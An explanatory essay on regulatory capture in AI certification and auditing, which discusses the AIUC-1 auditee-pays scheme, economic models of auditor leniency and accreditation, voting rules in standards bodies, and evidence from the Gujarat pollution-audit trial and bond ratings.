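# Keeping AI auditing and certification bodies independent of the industry they assess

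## What capture means and how certification is organized

Certification lets a buyer rely on a product without inspecting it. An outside organization checks a company, or something the company makes, against written requirements and issues a certificate if it passes. Organic food and children's toys have gone through such checks for decades, and accredited firms have offered them for AI since 2024. Certifiers usually earn their living from the industry they check, and over time they may come to serve its interests. Economists and political scientists call this capture.

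Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced in May that its agents had earned a certificate called AIUC-1. AI agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, using other software. The certificate belongs to a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, did the audit. The security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses its own auditor. It has many to choose from, as Sensiba, an accounting firm that does these audits, lists five competitors. The audit is repeated every year, so an auditor that displeases its client may lose the next one. Zeltser notes that auditors' promises of "fast and easy" work have already hurt the credibility of SOC 2, an older kind of security report.

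None of this is evidence that Schellman went easy on Fieldguide. In commercial certification, the company under audit normally picks its auditor and pays it directly, an arrangement called auditee-pays.

AIUC itself writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a four-to-eight-week process in which AIUC staff look for gaps in a client's controls, help close them, and then test the agent against simulated attacks before the auditor reviews the evidence. AIUC is therefore testing fixes that it helped make. Zeltser considers credit rating the nearest precedent. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that an insurer has good reason to be strict,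 because it loses money when a certified agent does damage. This argument is serious, but it holds only to the extent that AIUC keeps those losses itself and the vendors it certifies buy the insurance.

The scheme is still spreading. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, partnered with AIUC on a certification for AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. A few weeks later Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, addressed who audits the AI auditors in *Schellman CEO*. The article discloses that Schellman sells the services it discusses.

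### Defining capture

The modern theory of capture begins with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. In his account, an industry wants four things from the state: direct subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. Subsidies are often the least attractive, because new firms enter the industry to share them.

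Stigler's best illustration is state limits on truck weight. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the states, limits tended to be stricter where rail hauls were short, which is where trucks threatened the railroads most. Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have identified it with the idea ever since.

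Stigler's method infers the purpose of a rule from its effects. But every rule produces winners, so the fact that an industry benefits doesn't show that the rule was meant to benefit it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) addresses this problem with a narrower definition. Under this definition, capture occurs when regulation, as written or as applied, consistently or repeatedly favors the industry at the public's expense "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This excludes a single favorable ruling, as well as benefits that came to the industry by luck, by an official's mistake, or as the by-product of a good rule.

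Carpenter and Moss were writing about government regulation, but private bodies can also be captured. In *The Failure of Private Regulation*, a study of Manhattan banking, Yue et al. (2013) argue that market elites can take over institutions that firms created to coordinate their market, and use them to gain an advantage over everyone else. A private body has no statute to depart from, but it usually has a written public purpose, which can stand in for the public interest. A certification scheme is therefore captured when the influence of the industry it oversees steadily shifts its rules or decisions away from its stated public purpose and in that industry's favor.

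Capture comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the rules were scrapped or entirely replaced. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. Industry can also use its influence either to add rules or to weaken them. Stigler worried about rules that keep rivals out, while much recent concern is about "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. AI certification could have both problems at once if the paperwork were expensive enough to exclude small companies and the testing too lenient to detect problems.

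### Failures that look like capture

An overseer that hasn't been captured can still fail the public because it isn't good enough at its job. Until 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested facial recognition software without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. It therefore missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white people. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) attributes such failures to limited audit capacity.

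A 2023 executive order, since revoked, told NIST to write guidance for evaluating and auditing AI, but Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) note in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that the mandate came without funding. Late or thin guidance would therefore be weak evidence of industry pressure, since the lack of money could fully explain it.

Honest compromise is harder to tell apart from capture because the industry does get part of what it wants. Stigler mentions that US authorities spread television channels over many smaller communities, even though another pattern would have earned broadcasters more. This brought service to small towns while still giving broadcasters channels.

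Auditors also depend on expertise that only the industry has. An outsider cannot examine an advanced AI model properly without access to it and some knowledge of how it works, so *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI developers share both. An auditor who takes a developer's technical advice and checks it is doing the job well, but relying on that advice becomes dangerous when the auditor has no means of checking it.

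### The certification chain

Most certification schemes involve four parties. A standard owner writes the requirements. An accreditation body approves the firms that do the assessments, called certification bodies, and reviews their work. A certification body assesses the fourth party, the auditee, and issues or refuses the certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI, follows this pattern. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes it with a sister body for electrical standards. The accreditation bodies are ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies' competence, impartiality and methods, according to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*.

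| Link | Who pays | Who appoints or chooses | Who can dismiss whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard owner and accreditation body | Neither pays the other for accreditation | Governments or national standards institutes set up or recognize the accreditation body; ISO does not | Other accreditation bodies, which review one another, can withdraw recognition |
| Accreditation body and certification body | The certification body pays fees | The certification body applies, sometimes with a choice of accreditation bodies | The accreditation body can suspend or withdraw approval; the certification body can sometimes go elsewhere |
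| Certification body and auditee | The auditee pays | The auditee chooses | The certification body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the auditee falls short; the auditee can switch to a competitor for any reason |

Auditees pay the certification bodies that assess them, and those bodies pay the accreditation bodies that supervise them. A certification body needs grounds to withdraw a certificate and loses a customer when it does, while an unhappy auditee can leave without giving a reason. The accreditation body is supposed to correct for this imbalance, but it depends partly on fees from the certification bodies it supervises, and some of them hold several accreditations. BSI, the British standards organization, advertises accreditation for ISO 42001 from three bodies, so losing one would not necessarily stop it from certifying to that standard.

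Actual certification chains also differ from the diagram. BSI publishes the British editions of these standards and sells certification against ISO 42001. The owner of a private label has more power than ISO because it can choose the accreditation body and charge for use of the label. One such owner, AIUC, does the accrediting itself.

Independence is the degree to which an assessor can choose what to examine, reach a judgment and report it without influence from anyone with a stake in the result. Raji and colleagues judge it by arrangements such as who selects the auditor, who pays, and whether auditors must rotate. By convention, a company's audit of its own product is "first-party", an audit by or for its contractual counterparty is "second-party", and an audit by an ostensibly independent outsider is "third-party". But a consultant hired by the company may also be called a third party,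 so the label is a poor guide to independence. Stein and colleagues make a more useful distinction between outsiders whom the developer selects or pays and those who are independent of it, such as public bodies, government-appointed auditors, academics and civil society groups.

Schellman describes itself as independent because it assesses clients and does not advise them. This removes one conflict of interest, the temptation to approve one's own advice, but clients still choose and pay the auditor. An auditor in that position may be scrupulously honest, since weak independence makes capture easier but does not mean it has happened.

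### Five routes of influence

Industry influence can reach an overseer through money, votes, personnel, control of information and shared outlook.

Companies can influence an overseer by paying it and by threatening to stop. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks and drew fees from them, as seemingly trying to attract more of these "customers" with the promise of lax regulation. Companies that sit on the overseer's board or help decide the standard can also use their votes to get a weaker rule while following proper procedure. A third route is the revolving door, the movement of staff between overseer and industry. Staff who hope to move to industry have a reason to be agreeable to it beforehand. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009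 and mid-2010.

A company can control information by withholding what an auditor needs or by giving an overseer more technical material than its staff can process. It may also control what the public hears afterwards. Raji and colleagues cite the hiring-software company HireVue, which managed the publication of an audit it had commissioned from a consultancy.

Shared outlook is the least visible of the five. Kwak calls it "cultural capture": regulators tend to favor the views of people they see as members of their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social circle. In 2010, an employee of a large bank's regular regulator told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the employee for a member of a visiting team from a new consumer protection bureau.

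The psychological evidence for this is decent but indirect. Swiss officer trainees who were randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than others. In another experiment, people offered more money to players whom the researchers had labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Neither study involved regulators, and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that culture decided a policy. Cultural influence may also not be capture in the strict sense. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only where firms set out to shape the overseer's thinking for their own benefit and the public was harmed as a result.

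### What would count as evidence

According to Carpenter and Moss, anyone claiming capture must do three things. They must give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, and show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry. They must also show that the industry acted deliberately, not just that it had a motive, and that its action was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

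Even a suggestive document may not prove capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the young federal regulator of railroads, because he expected it to lean toward "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is a prediction by an interested observer and contains no direct evidence of what the commission later did.

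A lenient decision is even weaker evidence of capture. In a case from Kwak's chapter, Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on a credit card. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, would apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. The bank clearly benefited, but the ruling alone does not show that it brought the rule about, and the regulator may simply have read the statute that way. The harm to the public is also open to dispute, because one can argue in good faith that sparing banks from fifty sets of fee rules makes credit cheaper.

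The obvious way to check a certification body for capture is to compare its decisions with its own charter and published standard. An essay in ProMarket suggests a similar test for government agencies, comparing their decisions with what the legislature intended. Persuasive evidence would be a run of decisions that depart from the charter in the industry's favor, together with minutes, messages or threats to leave that tie those decisions to company pressure. Individual auditors can be checked more directly through back-checks, in which a second, independent inspector repeats a sample of the audits to see whether the original reports were true.

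This standard is hard to meet, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. They name the Civil Aeronautics Board as probably the closest American example. Stigler had complained that the board had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, but even there Carpenter and Moss find the industry's intent and action hard to prove. Designers of a certification body do not need to meet this standard. They only need to know which arrangements make auditors more lenient, and researchers can measure that without proving intent.

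### Three bodies to compare

Three older organizations have lived with these pressures for years.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) owns a label for products from responsibly managed forests. Campaigners, timber businesses and community groups founded it in 1993, and its members vote in three chambers of equal weight (economic, environmental and social). Separate certification bodies do the audits, and forestry companies choose and pay their own auditors.

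The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates the internet's domain name system. Most of its income comes from the companies that run and sell domain names, and those companies share formal power over its policies with other groups, including internet users and governments.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which took its present form in 2007, writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, supervises it. Nearly all brokerages that deal with the public must belong to FINRA and pay its fees, and its staff examine them.

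All three take money from the industry they oversee, but they differ in how easily a company can leave. A forestry company can change auditors or give up the FSC label. A company that sells domain names has no alternative to ICANN, and a brokerage that left FINRA would usually have to stop dealing with the public. Their safeguards also differ. The FSC relies mainly on balanced votes, and ICANN on open policymaking among many groups. FINRA relies on a government supervisor and a board on which public governors, who have no material ties to the industry, outnumber industry representatives.

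## What economic theory predicts about paid auditors and voting rules

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to go easy on it. Economic models show how strong that reason is and what it depends on, and so help to judge which safeguards should work.

### The value of keeping a client

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo set out the standard account in two 1981 papers, which *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarizes and criticizes. The first audit of a new client costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the business works. To win new clients, competing firms bid less than the first audit will cost them and plan to recover the loss from later fees. If the client leaves early, the auditor never recovers the loss, so the client can threaten to leave whenever the two disagree.

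In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) expected large audit firms to resist the threat better. A firm that hides one client's problems may lose its other clients if the truth comes out, and a large firm has more of them to lose. Those clients serve as a "collateral bond", like a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats. DeAngelo therefore treats size as a sign of quality, defined as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both find a problem and report it.

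Simunic and Stein object that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, on which the whole argument depends. The early evidence on size was also mixed. If buyers trusted large firms more, they should have paid them more. Across 397 American audits, the eight largest accounting firms charged about the same as smaller ones, but a study of 136 Australian companies found that they charged significantly more. Large firms may also have lower costs, which would hide any premium for trust. The argument also treats a firm as a single decision-maker, although a partner whose career depends on one big client may have different priorities from the firm.

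### A worked example

Suppose a certification body charges a client $100,000 a year for work that costs it $60,000. It expects five more renewals, so the client is worth $200,000 in future profit, ignoring interest. This year the body finds a serious failing. If it reports the failing, the client will move to a competitor. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that somebody exposes it, and it would then lose its ten other clients, each also worth $200,000. The expected penalty for keeping quiet is therefore 5% of $2 million, or $100,000.

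Keeping quiet protects $200,000 at an expected cost of $100,000, so leniency pays. The general condition is:

*q* × *m* × *n* > *p* × *L*

Here *q* is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing the client (100% in the example), *m* is the yearly profit, *n* is the number of renewals expected, *p* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the penalty. Leniency would stop being profitable if the auditor expected fewer than two and a half more years of business, or if the chance of exposure rose above 10%. The figures are invented, and the formula leaves out conscience, which keeps many auditors honest even when leniency would earn them more.

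Each row below changes one feature of the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Gain from leniency | Expected penalty | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| A third party assigns auditors at random every year | $0 | $100,000 | No |
| A pooled fund pays a fixed fee, but the client still chooses its auditor | $200,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| An inspector back-checks one audit in five | $200,000 | $404,000 | No |
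| One client supplies over half of the auditor's profit | $1,200,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| The auditor has forty other clients instead of ten | $200,000 | $400,000 | No |

Random assignment works because next year's business no longer depends on this year's report. In a game-theory model of rating agencies, Wang and Xu (2015) find that all agencies report truthfully when a third party pays them. But if a pooled fund lets the client choose which auditor it pays, the client still controls the same $200,000. The fund's fixed fee removes only the bonus a client could offer for leniency. If the client had offered a friendly auditor an extra $20,000 a year, the gain from leniency would have been $300,000, and the fund would reduce it to $200,000. To remove the rest, someone other than the client has to choose the auditor.

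The back-check row assumes that the second inspector spots 80% of false reports, which raises the total chance of exposure to about 20%. Repeating only one audit in fifteen would still raise the chance just past the 10% break-even point. The penalty must also be large enough. If exposure cost the auditor only $500,000, even repeating one audit in five would produce an expected penalty of about $101,000, and leniency would still pay.

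In the row about one dominant client, the auditor's total business is worth the same as before, but one client accounts for $1.2 million of it and five others for $1 million. The auditor now has more to gain from pleasing that client and less to lose elsewhere. This is DeAngelo's argument about size in reverse, and it suggests an auditor's dependence on its largest client is more informative than its total revenue.

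### Shopping for a good verdict

A company can get a flattering result even if no auditor lies. In a 2009 model by the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, rating agencies are honest but make errors, and the company being rated can collect several opinions and publish the best. Suppose an auditor wrongly passes a bad product 20% of the time. A vendor that privately consults three such auditors, whose errors are unrelated, has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass for that product. If each auditor erred only 5% of the time, the chance would be 14%. Vendors therefore gain most from shopping for opinions when products are hard to assess.

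*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) also allows the agencies to lie. In its model, a company wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating agency posts its fee, examines the investment with an imperfect method and shows the company the rating it proposes to give. The company pays only if it publishes the rating. Since a bad rating would put buyers off, the company refuses to publish it and the agency earns nothing. The agency therefore compares its fee with the expected damage to its reputation, and if the fee is larger, it rates everything as good.

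Inflated ratings sell because some investors take them at face value. Others understand the conflict of interest and ignore ratings they expect to be inflated. Bolton and colleagues conclude that ratings inflation is more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose bad ratings. They also conclude that it is more likely for companies that bring larger or repeated business. That was a realistic worry before the 2008 financial crisis, when twelve arrangers brought in 80% of the business in a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the Securities and Exchange Commission examined.

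In the model, adding a second agency often does harm because the company gets another chance to find a good rating, even though two opinions contain more information than one. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, likewise find that competing agencies inflate ratings more than a monopoly would. Wang and Xu get the same result when agencies rate only on request, but the opposite when agencies can publish ratings that nobody asked for. The rated company's control over what the public sees may therefore be a bigger problem than competition.

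In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main credit rating agencies under which companies would pay upfront, regardless of the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but companies can still hide ratings they dislike, so the economists would also require disclosure of every rating. They warn that an agency that has already been paid may put less effort into accuracy, which makes oversight of its methods more important. Upfront payment also does little to reduce an auditor's concern about renewals. In the worked example, the auditor could collect this year's $100,000 in advance and still worry about losing the next five years' fees.

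### When reputation is enough

Rating agencies answer that nobody would pay for their opinions if they lost their reputation, so cheating would be far too risky. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, challenge the common account that ratings lost their value once the rated companies began paying for them. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even under that arrangement. Some clients may even want a strict auditor. Simunic and Stein describe earlier work in which honest managers pay for a credible audit because investors could not otherwise tell them apart from dishonest ones.

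But a wrong audit hurts an auditor's reputation only if somebody finds out. Elamin's *Believe Only What You See* uses this to explain why ratings worked better for ordinary bonds than for complex mortgage products. In the model, a rating agency never reveals what it knows if nobody can ever verify its ratings. If there is any chance of verification, an agency that cares enough about the future will tell the truth, but when that chance is small, only a very patient agency will.

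Certification often deals with qualities that buyers cannot check even after they have bought the product. A person who buys a certified table will probably never learn how the loggers treated the forest. Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, points to the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which faced accusations of misreporting building safety at Rana Plaza, the Bangladeshi factory complex whose collapse killed more than 1,100 workers in 2013. Also in 2013, a French court held the company liable in a case over ruptured breast implants. Its revenue kept growing afterwards, though it might have grown faster without the scandals.

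The auditor must also have enough other business at stake. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, find that reputation disciplines a rating agency only when enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once those products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and when its reputation is good enough it always inflates ratings. This agrees with DeAngelo's point about collateral, but TÜV Rheinland's experience suggests that other business keeps an auditor honest only when its other customers would leave if its reputation suffered.

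For reputation to keep auditors honest, honest work must also be profitable. An auditor that barely breaks even on it has little future income to protect, so fierce price competition can weaken the effect of reputation even as it makes audits cheaper. Specialist assessors in a new field fall short on several of these conditions. They tend to have little other income and a short record, and it may take years for anyone to discover their mistakes.

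### What an accreditation body can add

Isman's model shows where reputation is not enough and how much a second layer of checking can help. The model assumes a single certification body, the case most favorable to honesty, and buyers who cannot observe quality themselves.

In her numerical example, stated in dollars, buyers value a truly good product at $100. Producing that quality costs the supplier $25, checking it costs the certification body $25, and the certification body can charge enough to keep the remaining $50. If it sells a fake certificate instead, neither company spends anything and the certification body keeps the full $100. Buyers then have a 10% chance of finding out, and if they do, they never pay for the certificate again.

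Suppose the certification body values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Honest work brings in $50 every year, a stream worth $500 today. Cheating once brings in $100 now and leaves a 90% chance of continuing as before, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × $500, or $405. The total is $505, so the certification body cheats. Isman's general condition for honesty is:

δ ≥ 1 / [λ(*U*/*c* − 1) + 1]

In this formula, δ is today's value of a dollar received next year, λ is the chance of discovery, *U* is what true quality is worth to buyers, and *c* is the combined cost of producing and checking that quality. With the figures above, δ must be at least 91 cents.

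An accreditation body can make honesty more profitable than cheating by making the certification body do part of its checking whether or not it plans to cheat. Suppose it enforces three-quarters of the checking, worth $18.75, and charges a fee of $14.26 to cover its own costs. Honest work now earns $35.74 a year, or about $357.40 in all, which is less than a dollar more than the roughly $356.50 from cheating once. The fee weakens the incentive to be honest, because it reduces the future profits that the certification body would lose if buyers caught it cheating. A fee above roughly $15.30 would make cheating more profitable again.

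In this example, accreditation makes the difference only if next year's dollar is worth between about 88 and 91 cents to the certification body today. A more patient body would be honest without accreditation, and a less patient one would cheat despite it. Isman cautions that measuring the real range would take careful calibration, but the example still shows that adding a supervisor doesn't guarantee honest certification.

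How a profit-seeking accreditation body behaves depends on how much buyers know. If buyers can judge the quality of accreditation, the body has to prevent fraud or nobody will value its approval. It prevents fraud wherever a body that served the public could, but at needless expense. In the example, it would enforce all of the checking and charge about $22. If buyers trust anything accredited, it can collect its fee and check nothing. Isman therefore concludes that accreditation bodies should not maximize profit.

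Competition makes this worse when buyers cannot tell accreditation bodies apart, because a body that does no checking can charge the same fee as one that does. The European Union lets each member state appoint only one accreditation body, while the United States allows several. Isman cites research that gives the concern about competition some real-world support. It found large-scale fake certification to ISO 9001, a quality-management standard, in China, mainly by certifiers accredited by private bodies that lacked international recognition.

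If buyers don't know that accreditation exists, they won't ask for it, and no certification body will volunteer to pay for it. Somebody then has to educate the buyers or make accreditation compulsory, as the Marine Stewardship Council, which owns a label for sustainable seafood, does for its certifiers. The model assumes that the accreditation body does the checking it promised. That assumption needs its own safeguard if the accreditation body depends on fees from certifiers that can go elsewhere.

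### Votes and vetoes

Strict auditors are of little use if the standard they apply is weak, and in many bodies members set the standard by voting. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake tend to do well in such settings. For example, a weaker testing rule might save ten companies $1 million each and cost ten million users $2 each. The users would lose $20 million, twice what the companies would gain. But each company would be willing to spend $100,000 on experts and travel to get the rule passed, even if the other nine did nothing. Each user has only $2 at stake and would benefit from other users' efforts without contributing.

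Stigler applied similar reasoning to politics. Voters have less reason to study a regulation than shoppers have to study a product, because one voter will almost never change the result. Most people therefore stay uninformed about rules that cost them little, while the industry learns the details and offers politicians votes and money. Neither argument implies that industry will always win. People also join campaigns out of conviction, and Olson thought that organizations could keep members by giving them private benefits. Still, a body that does no more than let everyone participate should expect companies to take part more often and to be better prepared.

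Voting rules can stop the largest group of members from outvoting the rest. Suppose a body has 300 members: 200 companies, 60 campaign groups and 40 community groups. With one vote each, the companies hold two-thirds of the total and can outvote everyone else. If each type of member instead forms a chamber with a third of the vote, any two chambers voting together can outvote the third. If a proposal needs a majority in every chamber, 101 companies can block it, but so can 21 community groups, or 7% of the membership.

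The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto players" for those whose consent a change requires. He argues that policy is harder to change the more veto players there are and the further apart their aims are. The invented body can illustrate why, with the strictness of its standard scored from 0 to 100. Companies want a score of 30, community groups 60 and campaigners 80, and each chamber supports any change that brings the standard closer to its own ideal.

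Suppose the standard is at 70. If two of the three chambers are enough to change it, companies and community groups can agree to lower it to 60 over the campaigners' objections. If all three must consent, the campaigners can block that change. But the same rule lets companies block an increase from 40 to 60 that campaigners and community groups both want. When every chamber has a veto, no standard between 30 and 80 can change.

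The veto therefore protects companies best when the existing standard is weak, and a strict standard can become weak without a vote. If new technology makes a standard of 60 only as demanding as 45 used to be, the companies have gained a weaker standard that they could never have won in a ballot, and they can block any attempt to restore it. The bargaining would change if failure to agree no longer left the existing standard in place. If the standard automatically rose to 85 whenever the chambers missed a deadline for revising it, all three would prefer a compromise between 75 and 85. If the standard expired instead, they would also have to negotiate, but they could settle anywhere up to 60, including below the old level. Under the same voting rule, the companies would have to consent to either clause before it could take effect.

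## Experiments and statistical studies of who pays and chooses the auditor

A safeguard that makes leniency unprofitable in a model may still fail in practice, since auditors can take side payments or invent results without visiting the site. The strongest evidence on real auditors comes from the industrial Indian state of Gujarat. Four economists and the state's pollution regulator changed how factories got their auditors, then sent independent inspectors to remeasure the pollution. Most other evidence is statistical and comes from bond ratings, car inspections and audits of suppliers' factories.

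### The Gujarat trial

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state for failing to stop factories from dumping effluent into an irrigation canal. The High Court then required polluting plants to undergo outside audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a research funder that supported the trial. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

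*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system's formal safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, a team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about $800. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had never taken.

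The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about $480 on average | Fixed at $900 in the first year; $700 to $1,050 in the second, depending on accuracy |
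| Back-checks | None that auditors knew about | One in five of the auditor's plant readings, unannounced |

The back-checkers came from engineering colleges that audited only a more polluting class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they were checking. They typically arrived about ten days after the auditor and measured the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how close their readings came to the back-checks. The closest half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the last quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

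Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules and found that much of what auditors reported there was false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. If plants had caused this clustering by tuning their equipment to comply by a small margin, the back-checks would have shown it too. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

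That figure fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, under the new rules. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to it by lottery than at a plant that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones, which is encouraging for any field where auditors are scarce.

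Plants under the new rules also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that ran the study, puts the reduction at 28%. This result is less secure than the one on reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Air pollution barely changed, and the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

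The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, probably because accurate reports led plants to cut pollution only when severe punishment was likely to follow. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants less than 50% over.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. Audit quality was also very low before the trial, when regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that audits were unreliable. A market where most audits are already honest has less to gain from such a reform.

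### Which part of the reform worked

With only 473 plants, the researchers had to test the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much of the 80% came from the lottery, the central fund, the higher fee or the back-checks. The lottery also gave plants auditors they had not chosen, which cut personal ties as well as financial ones.

Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began in January. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomize when the bonuses started, and something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules just after a back-check at one of them, perhaps because they realized that inspectors might turn up there too.

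Extra income alone probably did little to make auditors report more honestly. Firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra money whichever plant they were auditing, but they reported more honestly only at plants under the new rules.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund pays but plants still choose, auditors with a reputation for leniency still win business. Random assignment does not help much if the fee is too low to cover the work, and without back-checks a plant can still secretly pay for a good report. This argument agrees with the incentive model, but the trial did not test how the parts interact.

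Gujarat adopted only part of the package. In 2015 the regulator introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants began paying a set fee. But as of 2019, 3ie reports, officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves and had not introduced on-site back-checks. A former official said the regulator took up only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspects that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors prevented fuller adoption. The 80% figure therefore does not describe the system Gujarat runs, which lacks back-checks, the part most likely to catch a false report.

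Other regulators moved slowly. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes, but neither had adopted one by 2019. They had no existing outside auditors to reassign, and no court order like the one Gujarat had acted under. *Delinking Auditors from the Operations They Audit* (2018), from the campaign group Forest Peoples Programme, cited the trial's findings in a resolution to the palm oil industry's certification body. India's national audit rules of 2025 include random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Policy Circle's commentary on those rules, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, recommends pooled fees, as in the original trial. It also recommends targeting repeat audits by risk, whereas the trial chose them at random.

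### Changing who pays

American bond-rating agencies once charged investors for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, which offers a rare chance to see whether the source of payment affects ratings.

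Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. In an earlier summary of the work, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower a bond's yield by about a tenth of a percentage point and save the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

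Comparing the same bonds rules out the possibility that companies had become safer. S&P's ratings also rose only on bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the bonds were likely to bring higher fees or because their issuers had weaker credit and needed a good rating more. An unrelated change at S&P in 1974 is therefore a less likely explanation, but a single switch by a single agency is still weak evidence for a general rule.

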